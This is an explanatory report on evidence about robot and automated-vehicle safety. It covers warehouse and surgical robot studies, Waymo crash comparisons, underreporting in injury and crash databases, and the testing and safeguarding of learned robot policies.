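Robotic warehouses seem to have the opposite pattern from American factories. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran of more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. The study separates severe injuries, such as broken bones and traumatic falls, from less severe ones. Severe injuries were 40% lower with robots, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, but non-severe injuries were 77% higher, according to Humanoid Liability's *Warehouse Robot Injuries*.

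The machines do different jobs, which may explain the contrast. A factory robot often takes over a repetitive movement such as lifting or welding. Many warehouse robots carry shelves to a worker who stands in one place and picks items from them. The worker walks less and encounters fewer forklifts, but makes the same reaching movement more often and loses the short breaks that walking provided.

Simple comparisons of Amazon's robotic sites with its other sites have produced conflicting claims. OnLabor cites a union-backed report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at other sites. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time injuries in 2022. Both could be true, because the years and definitions differ. The union-backed report counted an injury as serious if it put someone on light duty, so a strained shoulder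 could qualify. Amazon also chose which warehouses would get robots, and those sites may differ in size, products and pace of work. The academic study has the same problem, although following warehouses over several years can reduce it.

### Randomised trials in surgery

Surgeons can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning patients to robotic or conventional surgery, so that the two groups differ only by chance. Results so far range from no clear difference to a moderate benefit. In the ROLARR trial of 471 patients with rectal cancer (Jayne and colleagues, 2017), surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of conventional keyhole operations, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger REAL trial in China (Feng and colleagues, 2022) found complications within 30 days in 16.2% of robotic patients and 23.1% of keyhole patients. Its surgeons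 were experienced with the robot, while some in ROLARR were still learning, so the benefit may depend on practice. Neither trial was large enough to compare rare equipment failures.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo (2026) compared its cars' crashes over more than 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counted every crash, regardless of who was at fault. The approximate totals below are calculated from the differences in crash numbers that Alvarez (2026) gives in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*.

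| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Air bag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals here include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human figures, so they are slightly too narrow. The first interval is wide because it is based on about three crashes. One more crash would have lowered the reduction from 94% to 92%, the figure in Waymo's previous update, so the change between the two updates is no evidence that the cars improved. Even the low end of the first interval is a large reduction.

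The human figures need a correction because they come from police reports, and drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report almost all of its crashes to NHTSA. According to the method published with earlier results, Waymo's researchers increase the human figure for injury crashes to allow for NHTSA's estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without the correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is not a large enough difference to change the conclusion. The researchers did not apply the correction to air bag or serious-injury crashes, which people are more likely to report.

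Quartz (2026) also notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo responds that it compares them with people driving in the same cities, and according to its safety pages, the human figures are for surface streets. The comparison is therefore fair for the current service, but it gives little information about freeways, snow or unmapped towns.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates also call the data incomplete. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's records, but the mileage comes from Waymo. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. Waymo staff also worked on that study, so it is more a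 check on the data source than an independent assessment.

The result also depends on which human drivers the robots are compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for the overall effect of replacing typical drivers, but a sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat. If a robotaxi replaces a bus journey, the passenger may be giving up a safer form of transport. These points don't cast doubt on the advantage over average drivers, but that advantage applies only to Waymo. A company such as Avride, whose cars repeatedly crashed in Texas, would need its own figures.

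### How many miles without a death?

Serious injuries are common enough for a comparison, but deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND worked out how this rarity affects comparisons, using a US average of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose that a system's true death rate is r per mile and it drives n miles. The expected number of deaths is r × n. If deaths happen independently, the probability of seeing none is:

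e^(−rn)

A high death rate would make a long run without deaths unlikely. The usual 95% standard rules out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the highest rate that remains plausible is:

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

To bring this limit down to 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. At four million miles a week, that takes about 16 months.

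Each death raises the number of miles needed, even if another driver caused it. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Waymo has already had a fatal crash under this definition. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. So Waymo's 220 million miles are not yet enough to show from deaths alone that it beats the national average. If a system were only 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need more than 10 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it.

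The same rule applies in factories. Suppose a worker and a cobot share a space for 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work, without an injury. The true injury rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per 10,000 hours, or 60 a year per 100 full-time workers. The average in Gihleb and colleagues' sample of fairly hazardous workplaces was about seven. An injury-free record at one workstation is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe.

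### Do earlier miles count after a software update?

The calculation assumes that the death rate stays the same for all n miles. A software update can break that assumption by changing how the cars drive. An August 2025 Waymo update, for example, made some cars drive on while a school bus was still stopped, and the millions of miles driven before the update could not have revealed the fault.

Suppose a fleet drives 255 million miles without a death, installs a major update, and drives another 20 million without one. The total, 275 million, is just enough to meet the standard. But the 20 million miles with the new software can only rule out death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human average. Adding the two together is justified only if the update did not make the car more dangerous, which is part of what the company needs to show.

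Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the driving unchanged and companies test new versions in simulation before release. A company that restarted the count with every release might also never reach 275 million miles.

Types of crash that happen more often can give an earlier warning. At four million miles a week and the rate in the table, Waymo's cars would have about five crashes with air bag deployments in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, they would have about ten. At the old rate, chance alone would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. Outsiders could make this check if Waymo published miles and crashes for each software version, but its comparison with human drivers combines the versions.

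## What do the reporting systems miss?

Nobody knows how many people robots injure in the United States. Agencies record some accidents under a general machinery code, and others are never reported to them. Reports that mention a robot often leave out what it was doing. The few existing measurements suggest that some systems miss half or more of the injuries they should record.

### Why did 61 deaths become 41?

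In October 2017, NIOSH said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related workplace deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne, also at NIOSH, later found only 41, even though that count covered two more years. The announcement did not explain how the researchers reached 61, and Layne's paper does not mention that figure.

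The first figure, 61 deaths, probably came from a looser search than the later figure of 41, so the difference is not evidence that robot deaths fell. Layne read every match and kept only the deaths that clearly involved a robot. In Ohio, a similar review removed 55% of the claims that the keywords had picked out. Layne's count must exclude at least 20 of the original 61 deaths, so a review that rejected a third to a half of them would explain the difference.

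Layne thought the count of 41 deaths was probably too low, because the search found a death only if its description contained the right word. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 descriptions. The search could not rely on brand names because CFOI staff remove proprietary information from the text. Layne later suggested that searching for "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) might have found more deaths. Suresh and colleagues searched for those words in Ohio, along with misspellings such as "robto", but a keyword search still misses any robot described only in general terms, such as "the unit".

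### Do the newer injury codes identify robots?

The older codes put 29 of the 41 robot-related deaths Layne identified under machinery, seven under vehicles and five elsewhere. A separate code for robots would remove most of the need to search for such deaths.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its coding system in 2022 and uses the new version, OIICS 3, for injuries and deaths from 2023 on. It is unclear whether the new codes separate factory robots from other machines. The Bureau's *Request for Comment* (2020) on the draft mentions new codes for drones and self-driving vehicles, but not for robot arms. In early 2023, Layne wrote that the Bureau was still exploring separate codes for robots.

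The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal occupational injuries by industry sectors and selected events or exposures, 2023* does not show how many deaths involved robots. It divides 391 manufacturing deaths into broad groups such as falls and transport incidents. A worker crushed by a robot would probably be counted among the 120 "contact incidents", along with people killed by presses, conveyors and falling loads.

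The new system also adds codes for what the worker was doing and where. These could identify deaths that happened during maintenance, which Layne had to work out from the descriptions. However, the Bureau planned to use the codes only for deaths, so they would not help with non-fatal injuries, which are much more common.

Even with a robot code, someone would have to search the records from 2018 through 2022 by keyword to extend Layne's count, which ends in 2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* warns that the revision breaks the series, so an apparent jump in 2023 could come from the new codes.

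OSHA has begun to apply the same coding system to employers' own injury records. The National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025) reports that the first coded release covers employers' 2023 injury logs and the more detailed reports on each case. Workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain high-hazard industries have had to send OSHA both the logs and the case reports since 2024.

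Researchers can now pull out every case with a particular code, such as the one for workers caught in running machinery, and read the descriptions for signs of a robot. The release also includes some of the large employers that are missing from Ohio's claims. But recoding relies on what the employer wrote down, so it cannot reveal a robot that the description does not mention.

### Injuries that nobody reports

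Employers often fail to file reports that the law requires. In 2016, David Michaels, then head of OSHA, reviewed the first year of Severe Injury Reports and estimated that employers did not report perhaps half or more of the injuries the rule covered. If the same was true of robot injuries, the 77 accidents that Sanders and colleagues found would represent 150 or more. That figure would still exclude Michigan and the other states outside the federal database.

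The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers misses many amputations, and less obvious injuries are presumably easier to miss. Largo and Rosenman (2015) combined medical records with compensation claims and found 4,140 work-related amputations among Michigan residents from 2006 to 2012. The survey's estimate was 1,770, or 43% of that number. Most of these amputations had nothing to do with robots, but finger amputations are among the main severe injuries that robot arms cause.

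Ohio's compensation data leave out the roughly one-third of workers whom the state insurer does not cover. If robot injuries were equally common among those workers, the total would rise from 1,076 claims to about 1,600. It could be even higher, because the missing employers include most of the very large ones, and large manufacturers tend to own many robots. Only 64 of the 1,076 claims came from workplaces with at least 1,000 full-time workers.

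Some insured workers do not file claims either. Suresh and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, lost work time and difficulty understanding the system as reasons. Rosenman and colleagues (2000) interviewed 1,598 people in Michigan with work-related disorders of the neck, back or arms, and only 25% had filed for compensation. If workers in Ohio filed at the same rate, the 222 robot-related overexertion claims there would represent nearly 900 injuries. This is only a rough estimate, since the two groups had different jobs and lived in different states.

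Carmakers can miss crashes even when they collect data from their cars. The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford was collecting data to evaluate BlueCruise but had not set up that data collection to send crash information. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators called.

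Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA replied that the existing reporting requirement already applies to information from any source, including news reports and customer complaints. That settles whether Ford had to report the San Antonio crash once it saw the post, but it doesn't answer Consumer Reports' main objection, because a company that doesn't look for crashes may never have anything to report.

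Reporting systems can also overcount incidents. NHTSA warns that some charts on its crash dashboard add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash.

### Late and combined device reports

Many reports from medical device makers reach the FDA after the usual 30-day deadline. In *The BMJ*, Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. The FDA received 71% within 30 days, another 4.5% within six months and 9.1% after more than six months. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. These figures cover all kinds of devices, so the share for surgical robots may differ.

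Late reports make recent trends unreliable. A study that ends in June will miss some accidents from that spring. If a manufacturer later files a backlog of reports, the database will show a surge even though nothing changed in operating rooms.

The FDA has also accepted summaries in place of individual reports. In 2019, Kaiser Health News found that device makers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to a separate database hidden from the public. The FDA ended that programme the same year and released the old data. Under a newer programme, makers of eligible devices can still combine similar malfunctions into one public report every three months, although deaths and serious injuries need individual reports. One entry could cover 40 broken cables. Counting entries instead of the events they cover will underestimate malfunctions and overstate the share of events that caused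 harm.

### Strain from working at a robot's pace

Some people get hurt because a robot changed their job, without the robot touching them. For example, a warehouse worker might develop shoulder pain from picking items off shelves that robots deliver. The worker might report the injury, and the employer might correctly record it as a strain from reaching, without either mentioning a robot.

Suresh and colleagues counted strains from loading and unloading robots, but only if the claim's description showed that a robot was involved. A new code probably would not solve this problem, because the immediate cause of such a strain is usually the box or the worker's own movement. Comparisons between warehouses with and without robots can detect a higher injury rate, but they can't show which workers would have avoided injury in a warehouse without robots.

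### Missing details

When Suresh and colleagues reread Ohio's 1,076 claims for basic facts about each robot, they often could not find them.

| Question | Claims with no clear answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Was the robot in a cage? | 590 | 55% |
| Did the robot have power? | 352 | 33% |
| Was the application collaborative or automatic? | 227 | 21% |
| Was the robot fixed or mobile? | 75 | 7% |

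These blanks make some results almost meaningless. The reviewers identified 150 caged robots and 336 uncaged ones, but couldn't classify the other 590. Caged robots would account for 14% of the claims if none of the unknown robots had a cage, and 69% if all of them did. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 31% (150 of 486), but that figure is reliable only if people were just as likely to mention a cage as its absence. Someone might mention a cage only when it played a part in the accident.

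The descriptions of deaths have the same problem. About a quarter of Layne's 41 descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain. In the other cases, the robot may have had no such protection, or the writer may not have mentioned it.

A worker or supervisor writes a compensation claim to show that an injury happened at work, so the claim does not need to include the robot's model number, software version, operating mode or sensor state. Without those details, an investigator often cannot tell whether the robot malfunctioned or followed its program. Suresh and colleagues recommend recording the model number, which would at least help to link accidents involving the same model at different plants.

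### What outsiders cannot see

Agencies sometimes know more than they publish. Layne knew the type of robot in 30 of the 41 deaths but could report it for only 17, because privacy rules prevent publishing data on very small groups. The record of a single death involving an unusual robot may be especially useful to engineers, but it is also the easiest to trace to a particular person or company.

Crash reports have a larger gap. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), companies may ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. These are most of what an outside researcher would need to investigate whether a software change had caused a new kind of crash.

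NHTSA still sees the complete report and can use it to find defects, but redaction prevents people outside the agency from checking its work or noticing something it missed. NHTSA says the law prevents it from sharing confidential information even with state governments, so a state transport department may be unable to read a company's account of a crash on its own roads.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the account of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. That seems right for basic facts such as who hit whom and how fast. An explanation of how the software planned its route could reveal more, but a company could remove that part and leave the rest of the account.

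### The 2025 changes to crash reporting

NHTSA reduced the SGO's requirements on 16 June 2025. Mayer Brown's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the change as part of a wider policy that also aims to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation. The main differences were:

| Situation | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day and update it within ten | Report within five days and update it the next month if key facts change |
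| A Level 2 car needs towing, but the crash has no other trigger | Report within five days | No report |
| Another vehicle hits an automated driving system (ADS) car, with no serious consequences and damage of $1,000 or less | Monthly report | No report |
| Several companies know about the same crash | Each one reports it | One report is enough unless another company has different information |
| A company has no crashes to report that month | It must confirm this | No report |

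NHTSA's case for the longer deadline is fairly strong. The agency says the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although its follow-up often began several days later. Companies also usually contacted NHTSA directly about the most serious crashes. Some evidence could disappear in the extra four days, but the shorter deadline didn't ensure honest reports either, since Cruise left the dragging out of its San Francisco report while the one-day rule was in force.

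NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, or about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies it expects to report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and automated-vehicle developers, says the true burden is much larger because companies must check every crash they hear about. It notes that manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate programme. Spending half an hour on each would take 9,000 hours a year, though many of the cars involved had no Level 2 system.

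The Alliance wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. Drivers must supervise these systems, roughly half of new 2025 models offered one, and the Alliance says NHTSA would still get good safety data from other sources. But NHTSA's older early-warning reports arrive only every three months, require someone to have made a claim, and don't identify which cars have Level 2 systems. Customer complaints would help fill the gap, but probably not reliably. NHTSA says the SGO's Level 2 reports have already contributed to numerous investigations.

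The Alliance also wants crashes to be reported only if the system was in use within five seconds of the crash, rather than the current 30, in line with a European rule. A crash would then go unreported if the driver took control eight seconds before hitting a barrier, even if the system had steered the car into danger. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the car are in control.

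Safety groups object that NHTSA cut the reporting requirements without fixing existing gaps. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the loss of Level 2 tow-away reports and says the amendment did nothing about underreporting by companies. A car can need towing after a serious failure even if no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital.

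The $1,000 threshold mainly removes minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an ADS car. In NHTSA's experience, these reports seldom lead to useful action, but some could help show whether automated cars brake in ways that surprise the driver behind. The threshold may remove fewer crashes than it seems to because, as the Alliance points out, even a small knock can damage expensive sensors.

The change also makes it harder to compare years. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes, and another vehicle strikes the ADS car in 63 of them. If 20 of those 63 are too minor to report under the new rules, 80 reported crashes remain, and the share in which the ADS car is struck falls from 63% to 54%. The cars would appear to cause a larger share of their crashes even though their driving had not changed. Almost all of the 1,493 crashes Wiacek analysed happened under the old rules, so later figures need adjustment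 before anyone compares them with Wiacek's.

In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on keeping the amended order for another three years and received 14. Most supported an extension, including the one from AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies. In May, NHTSA said it would keep the order unchanged for now, rejecting the Alliance's proposed cuts and Consumer Reports' proposed additions. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give both sides another chance to argue for changes.

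### Why are near misses almost absent?

Most of these systems record an event only if it caused an injury or a collision, so they leave out near misses. A worker who steps back just before a robot arm arrives doesn't need a doctor and has nothing to claim for. The main exception is the FDA's database, which includes many malfunctions that harmed nobody.

NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports because they would add to companies' paperwork. Near misses would also be hard to define. A warehouse robot that stops whenever someone crosses its path may do so 20 times a day, so 1,000 robots would produce 20,000 stops a day. Nearly all of those stops show the safety system working. The stops worth reporting, such as one a few centimetres from someone's head, would be hard to find without more information about distance and speed.

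Workers may also have good reasons to stay silent. At the Nebraska meat-packing plant where a robotic platform killed an operator, the company dismissed people who ignored the lockout procedure. Anyone there who had entered a machine without lockout and narrowly escaped injury would have risked their job by reporting it. In Alabama, the repeated entries without lockout shortly before Regina Elsea's death became known only because investigators examined the events leading up to it.

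### Estimating the missing cases

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose a state has 60 robot-related amputations in its compensation claims and 50 in its hospital records, with 30 cases appearing in both. The claims contain 30 of the 50 hospital cases, or 60%. If the claims also contain 60% of all such amputations, the true total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100.

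The general formula is:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of cases on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. In this example, 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different cases, so an estimated 20 are on neither.

The formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. This is often untrue for injuries, since a severe injury is more likely to produce both a hospital record and a compensation claim. Suppose there are really 200 robot injuries, half of them severe, and each list catches 80% of the severe injuries but 20% of the minor ones.

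| | True number | First list | Second list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Minor | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

The formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 68, or about 147, which is 53 too low. The large overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are. If both lists record severity, researchers can apply the formula separately to severe and minor injuries. They then get 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100 severe injuries and 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100 minor ones, for the correct total of 200.

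Dependence can also make the estimate too high. In Ohio, for example, a worker's claim would normally appear in either the state insurer's files or a self-insured employer's, but not both. With almost no overlap, m would be close to zero and the formula would produce a total that is far too large. Matching errors can also raise the estimate. If misspelt names hid five of the 30 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120.

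The method also misses injuries that have no chance of appearing on either list. If another 50 warehouse workers strained their shoulders keeping up with robots, and nobody connected the strains with the robots, n1, n2, m and the estimate would all stay the same.

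## What changes when a robot's behaviour is learned?

After an accident with a conventional industrial robot, an investigator can read the program and run it again to see where the arm goes. The movements of a robot with learned behaviour come from a trained model, which contains no written rule such as "stop if a hand is near the gripper". In recent experiments, robots controlled by such models often hit obstacles and simulated people unless engineers added a safeguard. Humanoid robots have struck people at public shows, but no known case establishes that a learned model caused an injury.

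### From camera image to movement

Roboticists call the software that chooses a robot's next movement a policy. Much recent research uses vision-language-action models, and *SAFE* (2025) explains how developers build them. They start with a model that has already learned to relate images to text, add a part that outputs movement commands, and train the result on large collections of robot recordings. The finished policy then repeats a short cycle:

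1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors measure the robot's joints.
2. The model receives this data together with an instruction, such as "put the cup in the bowl".
3. It outputs the next few movements.
4. A conventional controller turns those movements into motor commands.

In *VLSA* (2025), the model ran 15 times a second and the motor controller 1,000 times. *Helix*, the model in the humanoid robots of the Californian company Figure, has a slower part that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster part that outputs motor actions 200 times a second.

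Training adjusts the model's numerical settings until the robot's movements resemble those in the recordings. If the people who made the recordings always steered around cups, the trained robot will probably do the same in similar scenes. But nobody wrote a rule about cups, so the robot might not avoid one in an unusual place.

### Why are accidents harder to reconstruct?

The gantry robot that killed a Michigan worker in 2001 repeated a fixed cycle, so anyone who had watched it once could predict the next movement. When a robot's behaviour is learned, its movements depend on everything in the camera image, including the lighting and objects unrelated to the task. An investigator who restages an accident with a different box on the table may therefore see the robot move differently.

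Some learned policies build each movement from random noise, so a robot may move differently each time it is in an identical scene. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous movement in 2% of runs in a particular scene. An investigator who reran the scene ten times would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98¹⁰), and would need about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Saving the random numbers along with the images can make an exact rerun possible, but the rerun would not explain why the model produced that movement.

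Updates can also cause problems, because one model may control many behaviours. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes a robot that learns from data to walk, grip and use tools, without a separate controller for each. Retraining it to squeeze past furniture could also change how it holds a glass. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way, when a change to the car's predictions affected how it responded to a bus.

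A risk assessment for a factory robot normally lists its tasks, tools and workpieces. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may receive one that nobody considered, such as a request to fetch a kitchen knife. The company could restrict the robot to an approved list of tasks, but this would make it much less flexible.

Gaps in the training data may also cause a failure. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested this by retraining its π0.5 model without particular sets of recordings. The robot succeeded with unfamiliar objects 94% of the time when the model was trained on all the data, but only 31% of the time when one set of recordings from other robots was left out. This is strong evidence about a cause, but an outside investigator would need the company's data and a lot of computing power to repeat the test.

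### Measured failures on real robots

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports one of the larger tests, in which Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 unfamiliar homes. The same system completed 9% without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. Any human safety intervention counted as a failure, so the success rate does not distinguish a badly folded towel from someone having to stop the robot.

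*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) sorts failures by type. In a "repetition loop", the robot repeats a movement without making progress. In a "state mismatch", it acts as if the task were in a different state, for example carrying an empty gripper to the bowl after dropping the cup. A state mismatch is close to what Leveson calls a flawed process model.

Other experiments tested directly for dangerous behaviour. *RedVLA* (2026) used a robot arm that succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks such as placing a carrot on a bowl. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object and put cups in the arm's path. The robot picked up the knife in some tasks and knocked over the cups in others.

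*WAtcher* (2026) tested an arm in 60 layouts with a bottle in the way, a cup near the table edge or an approach that was too low. *VLA-Stem* (2026) put still and moving obstacles in front of an arm that was stowing and stacking objects. Both also tested an added safeguard.

| Experiment | What went wrong | Learned policy alone | With the added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedVLA, 10 trials per task | Grasped a knife or hit cups | More than 80% | No real-arm figure |
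| WAtcher, 60 layouts | Hazardous event | 43 (72%) | 6 (10%) |
| VLA-Stem, 15 trials per task and scenario | Hit an obstacle | 73–100% | 20–40% |

The researchers arranged these scenes to provoke failures, so the rates don't estimate how often the robots would cause accidents in normal use. They do show that success in a tidy scene is poor evidence of safety in a cluttered one. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found the same gap between success and safety in simulation, without adding knives to the scenes. Fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% still did something unsafe in 18–28% of episodes, such as pressing too hard or disturbing a nearby object.

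Most of these tests are also small. According to *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), researchers still usually run fewer than 25 trials per condition. Three collisions in 15 trials is a rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. In Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, the best of four models took about seven times as long per operation as a person steering the same arm. If people stay nearby, a slow robot exposes them to its movements for longer.

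### Do learned robots avoid people?

*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated person to 168 kitchen scenes. The person mopped the floor in the robot's way, moved objects it needed, closed doors it had opened or simply worked beside it. The strongest of four policies completed 61.9% of the tasks when alone. With the person present, it completed only 20.8% without touching the person and made contact in roughly half of all episodes.

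Not every touch causes an injury, and a real person would often step back, while the simulated one followed a script. The test still revealed a serious weakness, which is that a policy can receive new images many times a second without having learned to keep away from people.

The researchers then let a larger AI model supervise the policy. For each action, the supervisor wrote a short monitoring program that could stop the robot if, for example, someone came within 30 centimetres. In scenes the robot could complete when alone, 81.3% of episodes involved no contact, compared with 61.3% when the supervisor regained control only at the end of each action.

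While a real robot tried to hang up a mug or a towel, people blocked its arm or moved the target. The policy alone completed one of 40 trials, and the version with monitoring programs completed 25. These figures measure finished tasks, not injuries.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that even a correct decision can come too late to help. The monitoring program took 0.24 seconds on average to complete a check and stop the robot, while the supervisor took 4.3 seconds to decide what to do next. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 36 centimetres in the shorter time and about 6.5 metres in the longer.

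People have worked under supervision with robots whose behaviour was learned. In *Learning to Assist* (2026), a robot handed over parts and tools during assembly. The study recorded a "handover collision" whenever the robot touched an outstretched hand, and none of these collisions injured anyone. This is useful evidence about a gentle task, but weak evidence about a fast humanoid carrying something heavy.

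### Humanoid incidents and lawsuits

The best-known humanoid accident may have involved a fixed routine. In June 2026, a video circulated showing a robot kicking a young boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that local media identified the robot as a Unitree G1, and that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended".

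Such shows usually use programmed moves. If this one did, the accident resembles the gantry death, in which a robot made its normal movement with a person in the way. A trained model may still have kept the robot balanced, as one does in many modern humanoids. Lim also mentions a G1 whose swinging arm injured a child during a dance routine that March, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator.

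Even less is certain about a video from September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says that the robot was supposed to mimic human movements and seemed to malfunction. The kick could have been a control error, a learned movement or an accurate copy of someone else's kick, and the video alone isn't enough to tell which.

The most serious allegations come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Landymore, writing for Futurism, describes an alleged near miss in which a malfunctioning robot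 punched a refrigerator near an employee and gashed its steel door.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit the allegations in court. No trial had tested them by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Even if the refrigerator incident happened as he describes, the public does not know whether the learned model, a conventional controller or a hardware fault caused the blow. Without the lawsuit, this near miss might never have become public.

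Wheeled robots have led to lawsuits too. NBC News' *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a parking attendant's claim that a Starship delivery robot knocked her down at work in 2023. Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) adds that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over another alleged collision. It is unclear what part, if any, a learned model played in either case.

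### A separate safety controller

The usual safeguard is a simpler, conventional system that limits or stops the movements the learned policy generates. Such a system is safety-rated if engineers have designed and tested it to meet a stated level of reliability, often with duplicate circuits. It might only have to enforce a maximum speed and stop the robot when a laser scanner detects something nearby, whatever the task. Engineers can test those few rules much more thoroughly than a model with billions of settings.

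The trials in *Grasping in the Dark with In-Hand Proximity* (2026) used simple limits of this kind, though in a laboratory. The software capped how far each joint could move in one step and kept the hand within the space used in the training demonstrations, plus a 15-millimetre margin. The arm was set to stop on unexpected contact, and an operator could end the trial. The contact stop never triggered in the first 70 trials, so those trials don't show whether it would work when needed.

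More sophisticated filters adjust a movement before it becomes dangerous. Let h be the distance between the robot and an obstacle, minus a safety margin. The filter allows only movements for which:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is how fast that distance is changing, and α sets how strict the filter is. If α is 2 per second, the robot may close in at 1 metre per second when h is 50 centimetres, but only at 0.2 metres per second when h is 10 centimetres. When h is zero, it may not come any closer. The filter then picks the permitted movement nearest to the one the policy proposed.

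In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version that covers the whole arm and anything it is holding. In simulation, it raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%. Covering the whole arm matters because a robot may reach a dish successfully while its forearm knocks over a glass (*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, 2026).

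Some of these research safeguards also rely on AI models. VLA-Stem's safety policy is a trained model, and the monitoring programs in Chen and colleagues' study use another AI model to locate people. These safeguards can recognise more kinds of danger than a laser scanner, but they may also miss the same dangers as the policy controlling the robot.

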